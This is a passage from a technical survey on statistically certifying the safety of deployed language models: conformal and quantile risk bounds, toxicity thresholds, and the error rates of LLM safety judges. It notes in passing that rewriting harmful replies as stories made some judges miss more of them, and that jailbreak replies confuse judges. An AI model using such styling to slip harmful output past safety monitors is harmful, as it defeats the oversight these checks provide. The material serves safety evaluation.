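Liu, Qiao and colleagues also prove that if the deployer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify thresholds reliably for every possible shift, whatever the sample size. A procedure therefore needs some assumption about how the weights vary between queries, such as Park and colleagues' assumption that they vary smoothly within bins. In a test on real data, with questions about Wikipedia articles as the source and questions about news as the deployment queries, the method certified no threshold.

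### Scoring a few deployment queries instead

A small scored sample from deployment can give a tighter bound than a large one from elsewhere. At ε = 0.1, the correction alone lowers the curve by 0.111. The DKW formula subtracts the same amount for about 120 scored deployment queries at δ = 0.05, without weights or any assumption about covariate shift. The advantage is greater in the tail. With 39 such queries, a single order statistic can bound the 0.925-quantile below the maximum loss, which the corrected curve cannot do at ε = 0.1 with any number of source examples.

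The red-team experiment could have used this approach, since Detoxify scores responses automatically and Zollo and colleagues scored held-out responses to check their bound. They suggest that in other cases human scoring may be too expensive, or the queries may be too objectionable to give to annotators. To score responses directly, the hospital would need staff to write reference summaries for about 120 recent notes. Weighting becomes more attractive if the mix of patients keeps changing, because the hospital can recompute the weights from each season's unscored notes without new reference summaries.

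## Later methods and what they guarantee

Methods published since Prompt Risk Control often give much lower bounds from the same number of examples. Some of the improvement comes from better statistics and some from a different guarantee. Quantile Risk Control guarantees, for any sample size, that the risk over the population of queries is at most α with probability at least 1−δ. Some newer guarantees hold only for large samples or cover only the next batch of queries. Others hold on average over validation sets, or give a probability based on the observed losses.

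### A guarantee for large samples

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a toxicity threshold for a system that generates several responses to each query. They want to limit toxicity as people would rate it, but nobody can rate responses while a user waits. The live system therefore has to filter by an automatic score, which may disagree with human ratings. The method uses a rated validation set to find a safe cutoff on the automatic score:

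1. For each of n queries, generate a set of candidate responses. Give each one a machine score and a human rating.
2. For each possible threshold λ, keep the responses with a machine score below λ. The loss for that query is the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remain.
3. For each λ, compute an upper bound on the chosen risk measure from the n losses.
4. Starting from the strictest threshold, move to more lenient ones for as long as the bound stays at or below α.

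Suppose three responses have machine scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and human ratings of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 keeps only the first, for a loss of 0.05. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 both give a loss of 0.2. Raising the threshold can add responses but never remove them, so the loss never falls, even though the machine scores rank the last two responses in the wrong order. The method can therefore use the full δ without a Bonferroni correction.

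Because the loss is the worst rating in the set, the system may show the user any response that passes the filter. If none passes, it declines to answer.

#### Estimating the risk from sorted losses

The third step uses an L-statistic, which is a weighted sum of sorted losses. For any quantile-based risk measure (Chen and colleagues call these distortion risk measures), the estimate is

R̂ = Σ wᵢ X(i)

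where wᵢ is the integral of ψ(p) from (i−1)/n to i/n. For the CVaR at level 0.9 with 500 losses, the lowest 450 have a weight of 0 and the rest have a weight of 1/50, so the estimate is the average of the 50 largest losses.

For a large sample, the error of this estimate approximately follows a normal distribution. The upper bound is therefore

R̂ + z × σ̂ / √n

where z is the (1−δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For the CVaR at level β, σ̂ is easy to compute. One replaces every loss below the sample's β-quantile with that quantile, takes the standard deviation, and divides by 1−β. For a VaR, σ̂ depends on how densely the losses cluster around the quantile, so Chen and colleagues estimate it by resampling the data 1,000 times.

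For 500 losses in the same proportions as the ten in the earlier example, the sample CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.60. The standard deviation after the replacement is 0.09, so σ̂ is 0.9 and the margin is 0.066. The upper bound is about 0.67, compared with 0.82 from the DKW curve. The bound is tighter partly because it covers only the CVaR.

#### Why the guarantee is asymptotic

The paper's introduction calls the guarantees finite-sample, but the theorem proves only that the probability of staying within α is at least 1−δ in the limit as n grows. The theorem doesn't give a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes good enough.

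Like the textbook interval for the mean, the bound is unreliable when large losses are rare. If a prompt has a loss close to 1 on 1% of queries and close to 0 on the rest, its CVaR at level 0.9 is about 0.1, but about 13% of samples of 200 queries contain no large loss and give a bound close to 0. That is more than twice the failure rate δ = 0.05 allows. A Berk-Jones curve avoids this problem because it always assigns some probability to losses larger than any in the sample.

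The theorem also assumes that the losses have a continuous distribution. This assumption fails for a system that declines some queries, because every declined query has a loss of exactly 0. The failure probably matters little for the CVaR if the system declines only a small share of queries, because the zeros then lie far below the tail.

#### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 queries from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that often lead models to write toxic continuations. For each, they generated 40 responses with Llama 2 7B and kept up to 32 that were fluent and not too similar. They used 60% of the queries to set the threshold and the rest to test it, with δ = 0.05.

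The experiment used Detoxify scores in place of human ratings, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the machine scorers. The rank correlations between the two kinds of score were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. This setup let the researchers vary the disagreement without hiring raters, but real raters also disagree with one another and may object to things that no version of Detoxify detects. To repeat the experiment with human ratings, people would have to rate up to 192,000 responses to the 6,000 validation queries.

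L-statistics, DKW and Berk-Jones all kept the realized CVaR within the limit. The L-statistics method came closest to the limit and needed the fewest generated responses before one passed the filter. Its advantage grew as the CVaR covered a smaller tail. The system had to generate fewer responses when the machine scores were closer to the stand-in human ratings.

These results are average CVaRs over 15 repetitions for L-statistics and only 3 for Berk-Jones, so they can't confirm a failure rate of 5%. The experiments also used about 6,000 validation queries, so they provide little evidence of how the method works with a few hundred.

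The deployment method that Chen and colleagues suggest doesn't quite match what the theorem covers. To save computation, they propose generating responses until one passes the filter. For some validation queries, no candidate passes, so the system declines and the loss is 0. A live system that keeps generating until something passes will eventually answer such a query, possibly with a toxic response. To stay within the guarantee, the system would have to form its candidate set as in validation and decline if nothing in the set passes.

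### A guarantee for the next batch of queries

Shi and colleagues try to get a similarly low bound for small samples. Their method, Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control, involves a batch of N future losses, which they call test losses. The n sorted validation losses divide the range of possible losses into n+1 bins, and each test loss falls into one of them.

If all the losses are independent draws from the same distribution, any n of the n+N sorted positions are equally likely to belong to the validation losses. Each choice of positions corresponds to one way of distributing the test losses over the bins, so before anyone sees the data, every distribution has the same probability:

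n! N! / (n+N)!

To get an upper bound, the method moves every test loss up to the top of its bin and computes the risk measure. It does this for every possible distribution of the test losses, sorts the results, and takes the (1−δ)-quantile. For large samples, it draws distributions at random instead of listing them all.

For example, suppose there are two validation losses, 0.2 and 0.5, and two test losses. The maximum loss is 1, and the risk measure is the mean.

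| Test losses in the low, middle and high bins | Losses after moving up | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.2 and 1 | 0.60 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |

With δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.50, the third of the six means. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 1, because two examples are far too few to give a tighter one.

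#### A gap in the proof

The six distributions are equally likely before anyone sees the validation losses, but not afterwards. If losses are uniform between 0 and 1 and the validation losses are 0.2 and 0.5, there is a 4% chance that both test losses fall in the low bin and a 25% chance that both fall in the high bin.

The proof treats the rank of the actual distribution in the sorted list as uniform, overlooking that the order of the list depends on the validation losses. With two validation losses, two test losses, uniform losses and δ = 0.5, the proof requires the actual distribution to be in the lower half of the list at least 50% of the time. A direct calculation gives 19/48, or about 40%. The bound still holds in 62.5% of cases, because moving the losses up to the tops of their bins adds slack. The example therefore refutes a step in the proof but does not show that the method fails.

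For some risk measures, other arguments support the bound for a fixed setting. The problem does not arise for a VaR, because the order of the list depends only on which bin contains the relevant test loss. As the batch grows without limit, the VaR bound becomes Wilks's rule of using a single order statistic, and the bound on the mean becomes Gaffke's bound. For the CVaR, the main measure in the experiments, the printed proof does not settle whether the bound holds.

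#### Population or batch

Shi and colleagues state their first guarantee for the risk over the whole population, but the proof concerns the risk on the N test losses. Their theorem about the selected threshold also refers to the test losses.

The two guarantees can differ greatly for a small batch. Prompt B from the first example has a loss of 1 for 5% of users and 0 for the rest. In a batch of one query, the CVaR is that query's loss, so it is 0 with probability 95%. The prompt would satisfy a limit of 0.4 with δ = 0.1, although its CVaR at level 0.9 over the population is 0.5. In a batch of 500, the CVaR is usually much closer to the population value.

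A batch guarantee also applies to only one batch at a time. If a chatbot receives 500 queries a day and each day's queries form a batch, the guarantee covers any one day chosen in advance. The deployer should not expect every day to stay within the limit, even if the validation set was representative.

#### The comparison with earlier bounds

Shi and colleagues tested the method on outlining growths in medical images, naming objects in MS-COCO photographs and labelling emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of correct labels or pixels that the model missed, which never rises as the model returns more labels or pixels. Each of the 1,000 trials used 200 validation and 500 test examples, with δ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.4 on the CVaR at level 0.8. The table gives the results for MS-COCO.

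| Method | Share of trials within the limit | Average gap between actual risk and limit | Average number of labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 1.000 | 0.339 | 7.6 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones, one-sided | 1.000 | 0.325 | 6.8 |
| L-statistics | 0.841 | not reported | not reported |
| Occupancy-based | 0.959 | 0.082 | 3.3 |

The occupancy-based method used much more of the permitted risk than Berk-Jones did and returned about half as many labels. Its gaps were 0.120 on the medical images and 0.139 on the Reddit comments, compared with 0.324 and 0.336 for Berk-Jones. It stayed within the limit in 93.5% of trials on the images and 92.5% on the comments.

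The gap for Berk-Jones may be larger than it needs to be. The paper describes the older methods with the full δ and doesn't mention a Bonferroni correction, which would be unnecessary for monotone losses. But a rough calculation for losses of 0 and 1 gives Berk-Jones a gap of a little over 0.2 at the full δ, and about 0.33 if a correction splits δ across several hundred thresholds. The reported gaps are close to 0.33 on all three datasets. If the experiment included the correction, it overstates the advantage of the new method.

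The comparison is also unfavourable to L-statistics, which stayed within the limit in about 84% of trials on each dataset instead of the required 90%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method is invalid for small samples. However, its guarantee concerns the population, and they checked it against batches of 500, whose risk varies by chance. Even if the normal approximation were perfect, the expected share would be

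Φ( 1.282 / √(1 + 200/500) ) ≈ 0.86

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from testing a population guarantee on a finite batch. The remaining two percentage points could reflect the small validation sample.

#### Why it does not carry over to prompts

The method assumes that no loss increases as a setting λ rises. It then picks the smallest λ whose bound is at most α, using Bates and colleagues' argument for monotone losses. Prompts have no such order, so the deployer can't start from a safe end of the list and stop at the first failure.

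A deployer could instead compute an occupancy bound for each of 25 prompts with failure probability δ/25. If the bound is valid for a single prompt, this correction keeps it valid for whichever prompt the deployer chooses. The experiments don't test this correction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain.

Even for thresholds, the argument needs more work. Bates and colleagues rely on a fixed threshold where the true risk equals α. But the risk on a batch reaches α at a different threshold for each batch, so a bound that is valid at each fixed threshold does not immediately give a valid choice of threshold.

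### A guarantee on average over validation sets

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published in 2024, has no failure probability δ. It guarantees only that the expected loss on a new query is at most α, averaging over both the new query and the validation set:

E[ loss on a new query ] ≤ α

As Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, restate the rule, the deployer chooses the smallest λ for which

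(sum of the n validation losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. As with the occupancy-based method, a higher λ must never increase any loss.

To see why this works, suppose the deployer also knew the new query's loss at every setting. They could choose the smallest λ at which the n+1 losses average at most α. The new query is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The deployer doesn't know the new loss, so they substitute B, the largest possible loss. This can only raise λ, and a higher λ is safer. The losses need not be independent, only exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n+1 examples is equally likely.

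The rule requires very little margin between the sample mean and the risk limit. With 500 losses between 0 and 1 and a risk limit of 0.1, it allows a sample mean as high as 0.098, whereas Hoeffding's formula with δ = 0.05 allows at most 0.045.

In exchange, the deployer gets no assurance about the particular setting they chose. If half of all validation sets led to a threshold with a mean loss of 0.05 and the other half to one with a mean loss of 0.15, the guarantee would hold at α = 0.1, yet half of all deployers would exceed the limit. In an experiment on MS-COCO with 1,000 validation examples, Snell and Griffiths found that conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a guarantee that allows it would be a poor basis for approving a medical chatbot.

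The rule is unsafe for choosing among prompts. Suppose 25 prompts each fail on 11% of queries, the limit on expected loss is 0.1, and the deployer tests each prompt on 500 queries. A prompt passes if it fails at most 49 times, which happens in about 22% of samples. If the results for different prompts were independent, at least one would pass in more than 99% of samples. The deployer would then almost always launch one of these prompts, so the expected loss would be about 0.11, which exceeds the limit.

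#### Extending the average guarantee to the tail

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control from the mean to a family of risks that includes the CVaR. It also accounts for the later choice of threshold while training the model, which improved performance over only adjusting the threshold after training. The guarantee still requires monotone and exchangeable losses.

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) addresses spectral risk measures, which are quantile-based measures whose weight never falls as the quantile level rises. The mean and CVaR qualify, but VaR does not, because it puts no weight on the worst losses. For a continuous loss X, the paper writes the measure as an ordinary average of weighted losses:

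R(F) = E[ X ψ(F(X)) ]

This allows a weighted form of conformal risk control. But the weight on each loss depends on its rank in the true distribution, which the deployer does not know.

One version of Shi and colleagues' method limits the expected risk on a batch and needs no training. It averages over all distributions of the test losses instead of taking a high quantile. On MS-COCO, with a limit of 0.4, the average CVaR was 0.385. When the batch is a single query and the risk measure is the mean loss, this version is the same as conformal risk control.

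### A guarantee given the observed losses

Jake Snell, first author on *Quantile Risk Control*, and Thomas Griffiths object to guarantees that average over validation sets nobody has collected. They want a probability that applies to the losses the deployer has observed. Their approach comes from Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an integral when the function is known at only a few points.

The mean loss is the integral of the loss quantiles from 0 to 1. Each validation loss shows the value of the quantile function at one point, but its exact position between 0 and 1 is unknown. As with the occupancy-based method, the solution is to use random positions. The gaps U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ between 0, n sorted uniform numbers and 1 follow a Dirichlet distribution in which every set of gaps that adds up to 1 is equally likely. Between two observed losses, the method assumes the higher one, and above the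 largest it assumes the maximum B. This gives a random upper value for the mean loss:

L⁺ = U₁X(1) + … + UₙX(n) + Uₙ₊₁B

The deployer simulates L⁺ many times and approves a setting if at least a fraction 1−δ of the results are at most α. Each gap has expected value 1/(n+1), so the average of L⁺ is the quantity that conformal risk control compares with α. Bayesian quadrature uses a high quantile of the same distribution instead of its average.

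For the ten losses in the earlier example, the sample mean is 0.113 and the average of L⁺ is 0.194. The 95th percentile of L⁺ is about 0.36, the same as Gaffke's bound, because both methods perform the same calculation.

#### What the probability means

Snell and Griffiths state that, for any prior (initial belief about the distribution of losses), the mean loss is within the bound with probability at least 1−δ given the observed losses. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise describes their result as controlling the risk conditionally on the observed validation set. It also emphasises that the deployment data must come from the same distribution as the validation data.

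The statement about every prior is too strong. The gaps have a Dirichlet distribution before anyone sees the losses, but once the losses are known, a deployer with prior knowledge may have reason to believe the gaps are distributed differently. Suppose thousands of earlier tests have shown that a prompt fails on half of all queries, and then ten new queries all succeed. The deployer should still estimate the prompt's mean loss at about 0.5 and treat the ten successes as luck. The 95% bound from the ten losses alone is 0.26. This bound has a probability of 95% only if the gaps keep their original distribution after the losses are known, as the proof assumes.

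A deployer can still interpret the number in the ordinary way. It equals Gaffke's bound, so the 2026 proof by Vlassis and Thomas implies that, for one fixed setting, the number falls below the true mean in at most a fraction δ of validation sets. A deployer can therefore also use it for multiple prompts by dividing δ among them.

#### How it performed

Snell and Griffiths first used simulated data with only ten validation losses and a risk limit of 0.4. Conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 20.92% of 10,000 trials, and Bayesian quadrature with δ = 0.05 exceeded it in 0.11%. The average risk was 0.336 for conformal risk control and 0.176 for Bayesian quadrature, so Bayesian quadrature was very conservative in this test.

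On MS-COCO, the loss was the share of objects missed. The table also includes Bates and colleagues' method with Hoeffding's bound.

| Method | Trials above the limit | Average number of labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Bayesian quadrature, δ = 0.05 | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| Hoeffding's bound | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Bayesian quadrature greatly reduced the number of trials above the limit while adding only about 0.1 labels per image. The comparison with Hoeffding's bound is less informative because the Hoeffding-Bentkus and Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bounds would also have been tighter than Hoeffding's.

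#### From the mean to the tail

*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the method to spectral risk measures. It replaces each gap with the integral of ψ across that gap, so for the CVaR at level 0.9, only the part of a gap above 0.9 counts. For each threshold, it draws 5,000 sets of random gaps and estimates how often the resulting risk is at most α. An exact binomial limit and a Bonferroni correction allow for the error in this simulation, but not for the chance that the validation set was unrepresentative.

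The main theorem is that the true risk of the selected threshold is at most α with probability at least 1−γ, where γ is the permitted simulation error, set to 0.001 in the experiments. The proof assumes an oracle that produces gaps tied to the true ranks of the validation losses, which ensures that the computed risk is never below the true risk. The software draws the gaps independently of the data, so the computed risk can be too low. The paper describes this difference as a numerical approximation, but the theorem depends on the computed risk never being below the true risk.

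The results are consistent with this criticism. One version, tested on MS-COCO, set separate thresholds for images grouped by the model's confidence. The risk exceeded the limit in 1.4% of trials with 8 groups and 2.6% with 16. Both rates are below δ = 0.05 but well above 0.001. Some of these violations may come from measuring the risk on a finite test set. The method may well work at the level of δ, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

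The experiments also show that a strict tail limit can require much larger outputs. In one test, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, returned a set of possible labels for each ImageNet photograph. The sets contained 6.2 labels on average with a limit on the mean error, and 101 with the same limit on the CVaR at level 0.9. For a loss of 0 or 1, the CVaR at level 0.9 is ten times the error rate, as long as that rate is at most 10%. A CVaR limit of 0.1 therefore allows the sets to miss the right label at most 1% of the time.

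### The guarantees compared

The table separates what each method supports from what a deployer could build with its bound. "Monotone" means no loss rises as the threshold moves in the safe direction. All methods require validation data that represent the queries in deployment.

| Method | Guarantee | Other main assumptions | Usable for thresholds | Usable for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile Risk Control | Population risk at most α with probability at least 1−δ, for any sample size | Independent losses; a known maximum for the mean and CVaR | Yes, with a Bonferroni correction if losses are not monotone | Yes, with a Bonferroni correction |
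| L-statistics | The same, but only as the sample grows without limit | Independent, bounded losses with a continuous distribution | Yes, if monotone | Approximately, with a bound for each prompt at δ/m |
| Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control | Risk on the next batch at most α with probability at least 1−δ; the proof has gaps | Independent losses with a known maximum | Tested for monotone losses | Not as published |
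| Conformal risk control | Expected loss at most α, averaged over validation sets | Exchangeable losses with a known maximum | Yes, if monotone | No |
| Bayesian quadrature | Mean loss at most α with probability at least 1−δ given the observed losses; also valid over repeated samples for a fixed setting | Independent losses with a known maximum | Yes, if monotone | Yes, as Gaffke's bound at δ/m |
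| *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* | Spectral risk at most α, but the proof requires the true ranks of the losses | Independent losses with a known maximum | Tested for monotone losses | Not established |

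## How the guarantee fails in use

The proofs of these bounds assume that the deployer measured the right losses on the same system that will be deployed, with independent queries that weren't used to write the prompts. A deployer can break any of these assumptions without noticing, and most such mistakes make the bound too low.

### When the score is wrong

The bound applies only to the scores the scorer assigns, as with Detoxify in the chatbot experiment. Zollo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and expect better scoring methods to strengthen the guarantees directly.

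Suppose the chatbot owner wants people to find at most 7.5% of replies harmful, but relies on a scorer that misses 5% of the harmful ones. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, h the share of these that the scorer flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = hθ + f(1 − θ)

With h = 0.95 and no false alarms, a flagged share of 7.5% means that 7.9% of replies are harmful. To keep harmful replies at 7.5%, the owner has to limit the flagged share to 7.1%. With one fixed prompt and 500 queries, the lower limit reduces the number of flagged replies allowed from 27 to 25.

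False alarms have the opposite effect, and they matter more than the same rate of misses because most replies are harmless. If the scorer misses 5% of harmful replies and also flags 2% of harmless ones, it flags 9.0% of the replies for a prompt with 7.5% harmful replies, so the uncorrected test is too strict. At this level of harm, a false alarm rate of only 0.4% cancels out the misses.

#### How large the errors are

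Language models now do much of this scoring and are known in the literature as judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 replies, half of them labelled harmful by humans. Another model then rewrote the replies as stories, and new human labels confirmed that the rewriting had not changed which ones were harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Missed after rewriting | Flagged after rewriting |
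|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 replies, so small differences mean little, but the number of replies HarmBench missed rose from 6 to 18. Prompts often change the style of the replies, so when choosing between prompts, one that asks for a storytelling tone could look safer only because the judge misses more harmful replies.

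Other human checks found that judges both missed harmful replies and flagged harmless ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful replies among the 270 checked. Its reported precision implies that about 195 of the 270 were harmful, so it missed about 13% of the harmful ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge missed only 3 of 186 harmful replies but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. All 43 refused the request and then discussed the topic safely. That judge would flag about 14% of replies from a chatbot that never gave a harmful one. Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

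*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did little better than chance on replies to attacks designed to get around a model's safety training. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. The result therefore mainly concerns false alarms and is weak evidence about ordinary queries. On some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so adding more judges cannot replace human labels.

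#### Correcting the limit with human labels

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on harm, α, into a limit on the flagged share:

α′ = f + (h − f)α

They estimate h and f from a small set of replies that people have labelled, then lower α′ to allow for sampling error. Suppose people label 420 replies and find 20 harmful ones. The judge flags 19 of these and 8 of the 400 harmless replies, so h is about 0.95 and f about 0.02. With α = 0.075, α′ is 0.090. If the judge scores another 10,000 replies, the allowance for sampling error at δ = 0.05 is 0.013, and the prompt passes if the judge flags fewer than about 766 of them, which corresponds to a true harmful share of about 6.1%. If only the 420 human labels were used, the prompt could pass with at most 22 harmful replies, or 5.2%.

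The paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples, but its theorem includes error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. Twenty harmful replies are a small sample, since a judge that catches only 78% of harmful replies would still flag at least 19 of 20 about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact binomial limits for such cases in future work.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to estimate the true rate with a confidence interval. In one of its examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Even with unlimited judge scores, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human labels, and that interval is still too wide to check a limit of 7.5%.

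Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average human label and adjusts it by comparing the judge's averages on the two sets:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge average on the large set − judge average on the labelled set)

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, good models usually passed tests of this kind more often than they passed Feng and colleagues' own method. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) applies the idea to risk control, so that unlabelled examples can tighten the result without invalidating the guarantee.

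The deployer can't safely measure a judge's errors on one system and reuse the result for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that on biology questions, one judge had an h − f of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler compared models, not prompts, but style affects judges, which suggests that changing the prompt could cause the same problem. Labelling 420 replies for each of 25 prompts would take 10,500 human ratings. The deployer would need fewer ratings if they chose one prompt using the judge and then tested only that prompt with human labels on fresh queries.

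These corrections work for the share of replies that fail, but not for the CVaR. The toxicity study by Chen and colleagues does bound the tail of human ratings, but its method would need people to rate every candidate reply in the validation set.

### When the validation results shaped the prompts

If a deployer writes a new prompt in response to the validation results, the guarantee does not cover that prompt, even if the Bonferroni correction counts it as one more candidate. A different sample would have led to a different prompt, so the correction would have to cover every prompt the deployer might have written, and there is no way to count those.

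Recent studies of prompt optimization show how results shrink on new data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained 7.9 percentage points on average on the examples used to improve them, but only 5.2 on test examples. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the original examples, three got worse on the test examples. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also found a smaller gain on 500 new tasks than on the 24 used for selection, and attributes the difference to the small sample and a noisy judge. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 new ones.

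A loss of 2.7 points is smaller than Hoeffding's margin of 5.5 points for 500 examples, so a bound might still hold despite this much overfitting. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. But the deployer has no guarantee that the overfitting will be small in their case.

The simplest remedy is to write and improve prompts on one set of queries, then test the final list on another. A deployer can also reuse the validation set if the person or program writing the prompts learns only whether each one passed. Suppose the deployer tests one prompt per round for up to ten rounds and stops at the first pass. Each new prompt is needed only if all the earlier ones failed, so there are only ten prompts the deployer could ever test, whatever the data, and using δ/10 for each is enough.

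If the search continues after a pass, each result can lead to a different next prompt, so ten rounds allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible prompts. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.073 for ten prompts and 0.100 for 1,023. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* uses this kind of correction for AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same benchmark. A deployer whose approved set is empty therefore may not need new queries, provided they fixed the number of rounds in advance and saw only the pass-or-fail results.

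The same problem arises when choosing a judge. If the deployer tries several judges on the human-labelled set and keeps the most favourable one, Feng and colleagues' correction no longer holds. They recommend choosing the judge on separate data or, if that is impossible, applying a Bonferroni correction.

### When the examples depend on each other

Ten replies in one conversation are not independent draws, because an angry user or a misunderstood request can make several of them bad together. The sample then contains less information than its size suggests, so the bound is too low more often than δ allows.

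Suppose the chatbot owner scores 500 replies, ten from each of 50 conversations. In an extreme case, every reply in a conversation is toxic or none is, and 7.5% of conversations are toxic. The binomial rule allows 27 toxic replies, so the prompt passes if the sample contains at most two toxic conversations. This happens in about 27% of samples, although the owner intended to limit the chance to 5%.

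The remedy is to treat the conversation as the unit and give each conversation a single loss. This reduces the sample size to 50 and raises the DKW margin from 0.055 to 0.173. For confidence intervals, Fiedler similarly advises resampling whatever unit matches the design of the evaluation. If each user in the sample has several conversations, the unit should be the user.

Changing the unit also changes what the guarantee covers. If the loss is the highest toxicity in the conversation, the bound limits the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply, which is much stricter than the same limit on individual replies. If each of ten replies independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, 9.6% of conversations contain a toxic reply, so the prompt would fail a 7.5% limit.

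If a conversation's loss is the average over its replies, long and short conversations count equally. Suppose half of all conversations have one reply with a loss of 0, and the other half have 19 replies with a loss of 0.1 each. The mean loss is 0.05 per conversation but 0.095 per reply. To keep the mean loss per reply at or below α, the deployer can add up (loss − α) over the replies in each conversation and test whether the expected total is at most 0. This requires a maximum conversation length, because otherwise the total has no upper limit.

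The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that takes many steps to complete a task. A mistake at step 3 can cause errors at steps 4 to 40, so 500 runs of 40 steps give a sample of 500, not 20,000. The runs are independent only if the deployer resets the agent's memory, files and accounts between them.

Losses measured on recorded conversations may also be unrepresentative, because the user's second message responded to the model's first reply under the old prompt. With a new prompt, the user might have written something else. To get representative losses, the deployer has to run each prompt in live conversations or with a simulated user who behaves like a real one.

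### When the system or its users change

Raising the temperature, adding web search or changing how much of the conversation the model can see alters the loss distribution. The old bound doesn't show whether the risk has gone up or down. Zollo and colleagues allow the temperature to vary between replies, as long as its distribution is the same in validation and in use. For models accessed through a company's interface, they also require that nobody has modified the model without the deployer's knowledge.

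That condition is hard to check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. A deployer can ask the provider for a fixed model version and record every setting. If the provider releases a new version, the deployer can treat each combination of prompt and version as a separate candidate. With 25 prompts and up to four versions, each bound would use δ/100, which raises Hoeffding's margin for 500 examples from 0.079 to 0.087. This approach works only if the provider has not trained the new version on the validation queries.

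Scoring a sample of live replies can reveal changes that the provider has not announced. Suppose the owner checks 100 independent replies a week and investigates if 13 or more are toxic. If the true rate is 7.5%, the owner will investigate in about 4% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 15%, the owner will investigate in about 75% of weeks.

Users can also change their queries in response to the system. If they find a phrase that always gets a harmful reply and 10% of queries start to include it, the harmful share will exceed 7.5% however well the prompt did in validation. Reweighting for covariate shift cannot help if the old queries contain nothing similar. Zollo and colleagues recommend testing with red-team queries, but acknowledge that a truly adversarial distribution is hard to sample in advance. The resulting bound covers attacks like those the red team tried. As users find other methods,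 the deployer needs to test again with new attacks.

### When the failure is too rare to sample

If none of 500 independent replies is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 0.6%. A service that answers a million queries a day could still give nearly 6,000 harmful replies daily. To show at the same confidence level that the share is below one in a million, the deployer would need about three million replies with none harmful.

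Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating how likely it is to produce a harmful reply. A query may get a refusal nearly every time but a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They use the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p of a harmful reply, either by sampling many replies or from the model's internal probabilities.
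2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a more dangerous query.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

For example, suppose the line passes through a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

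| Number of queries | −ln p | Chance of a harmful reply to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
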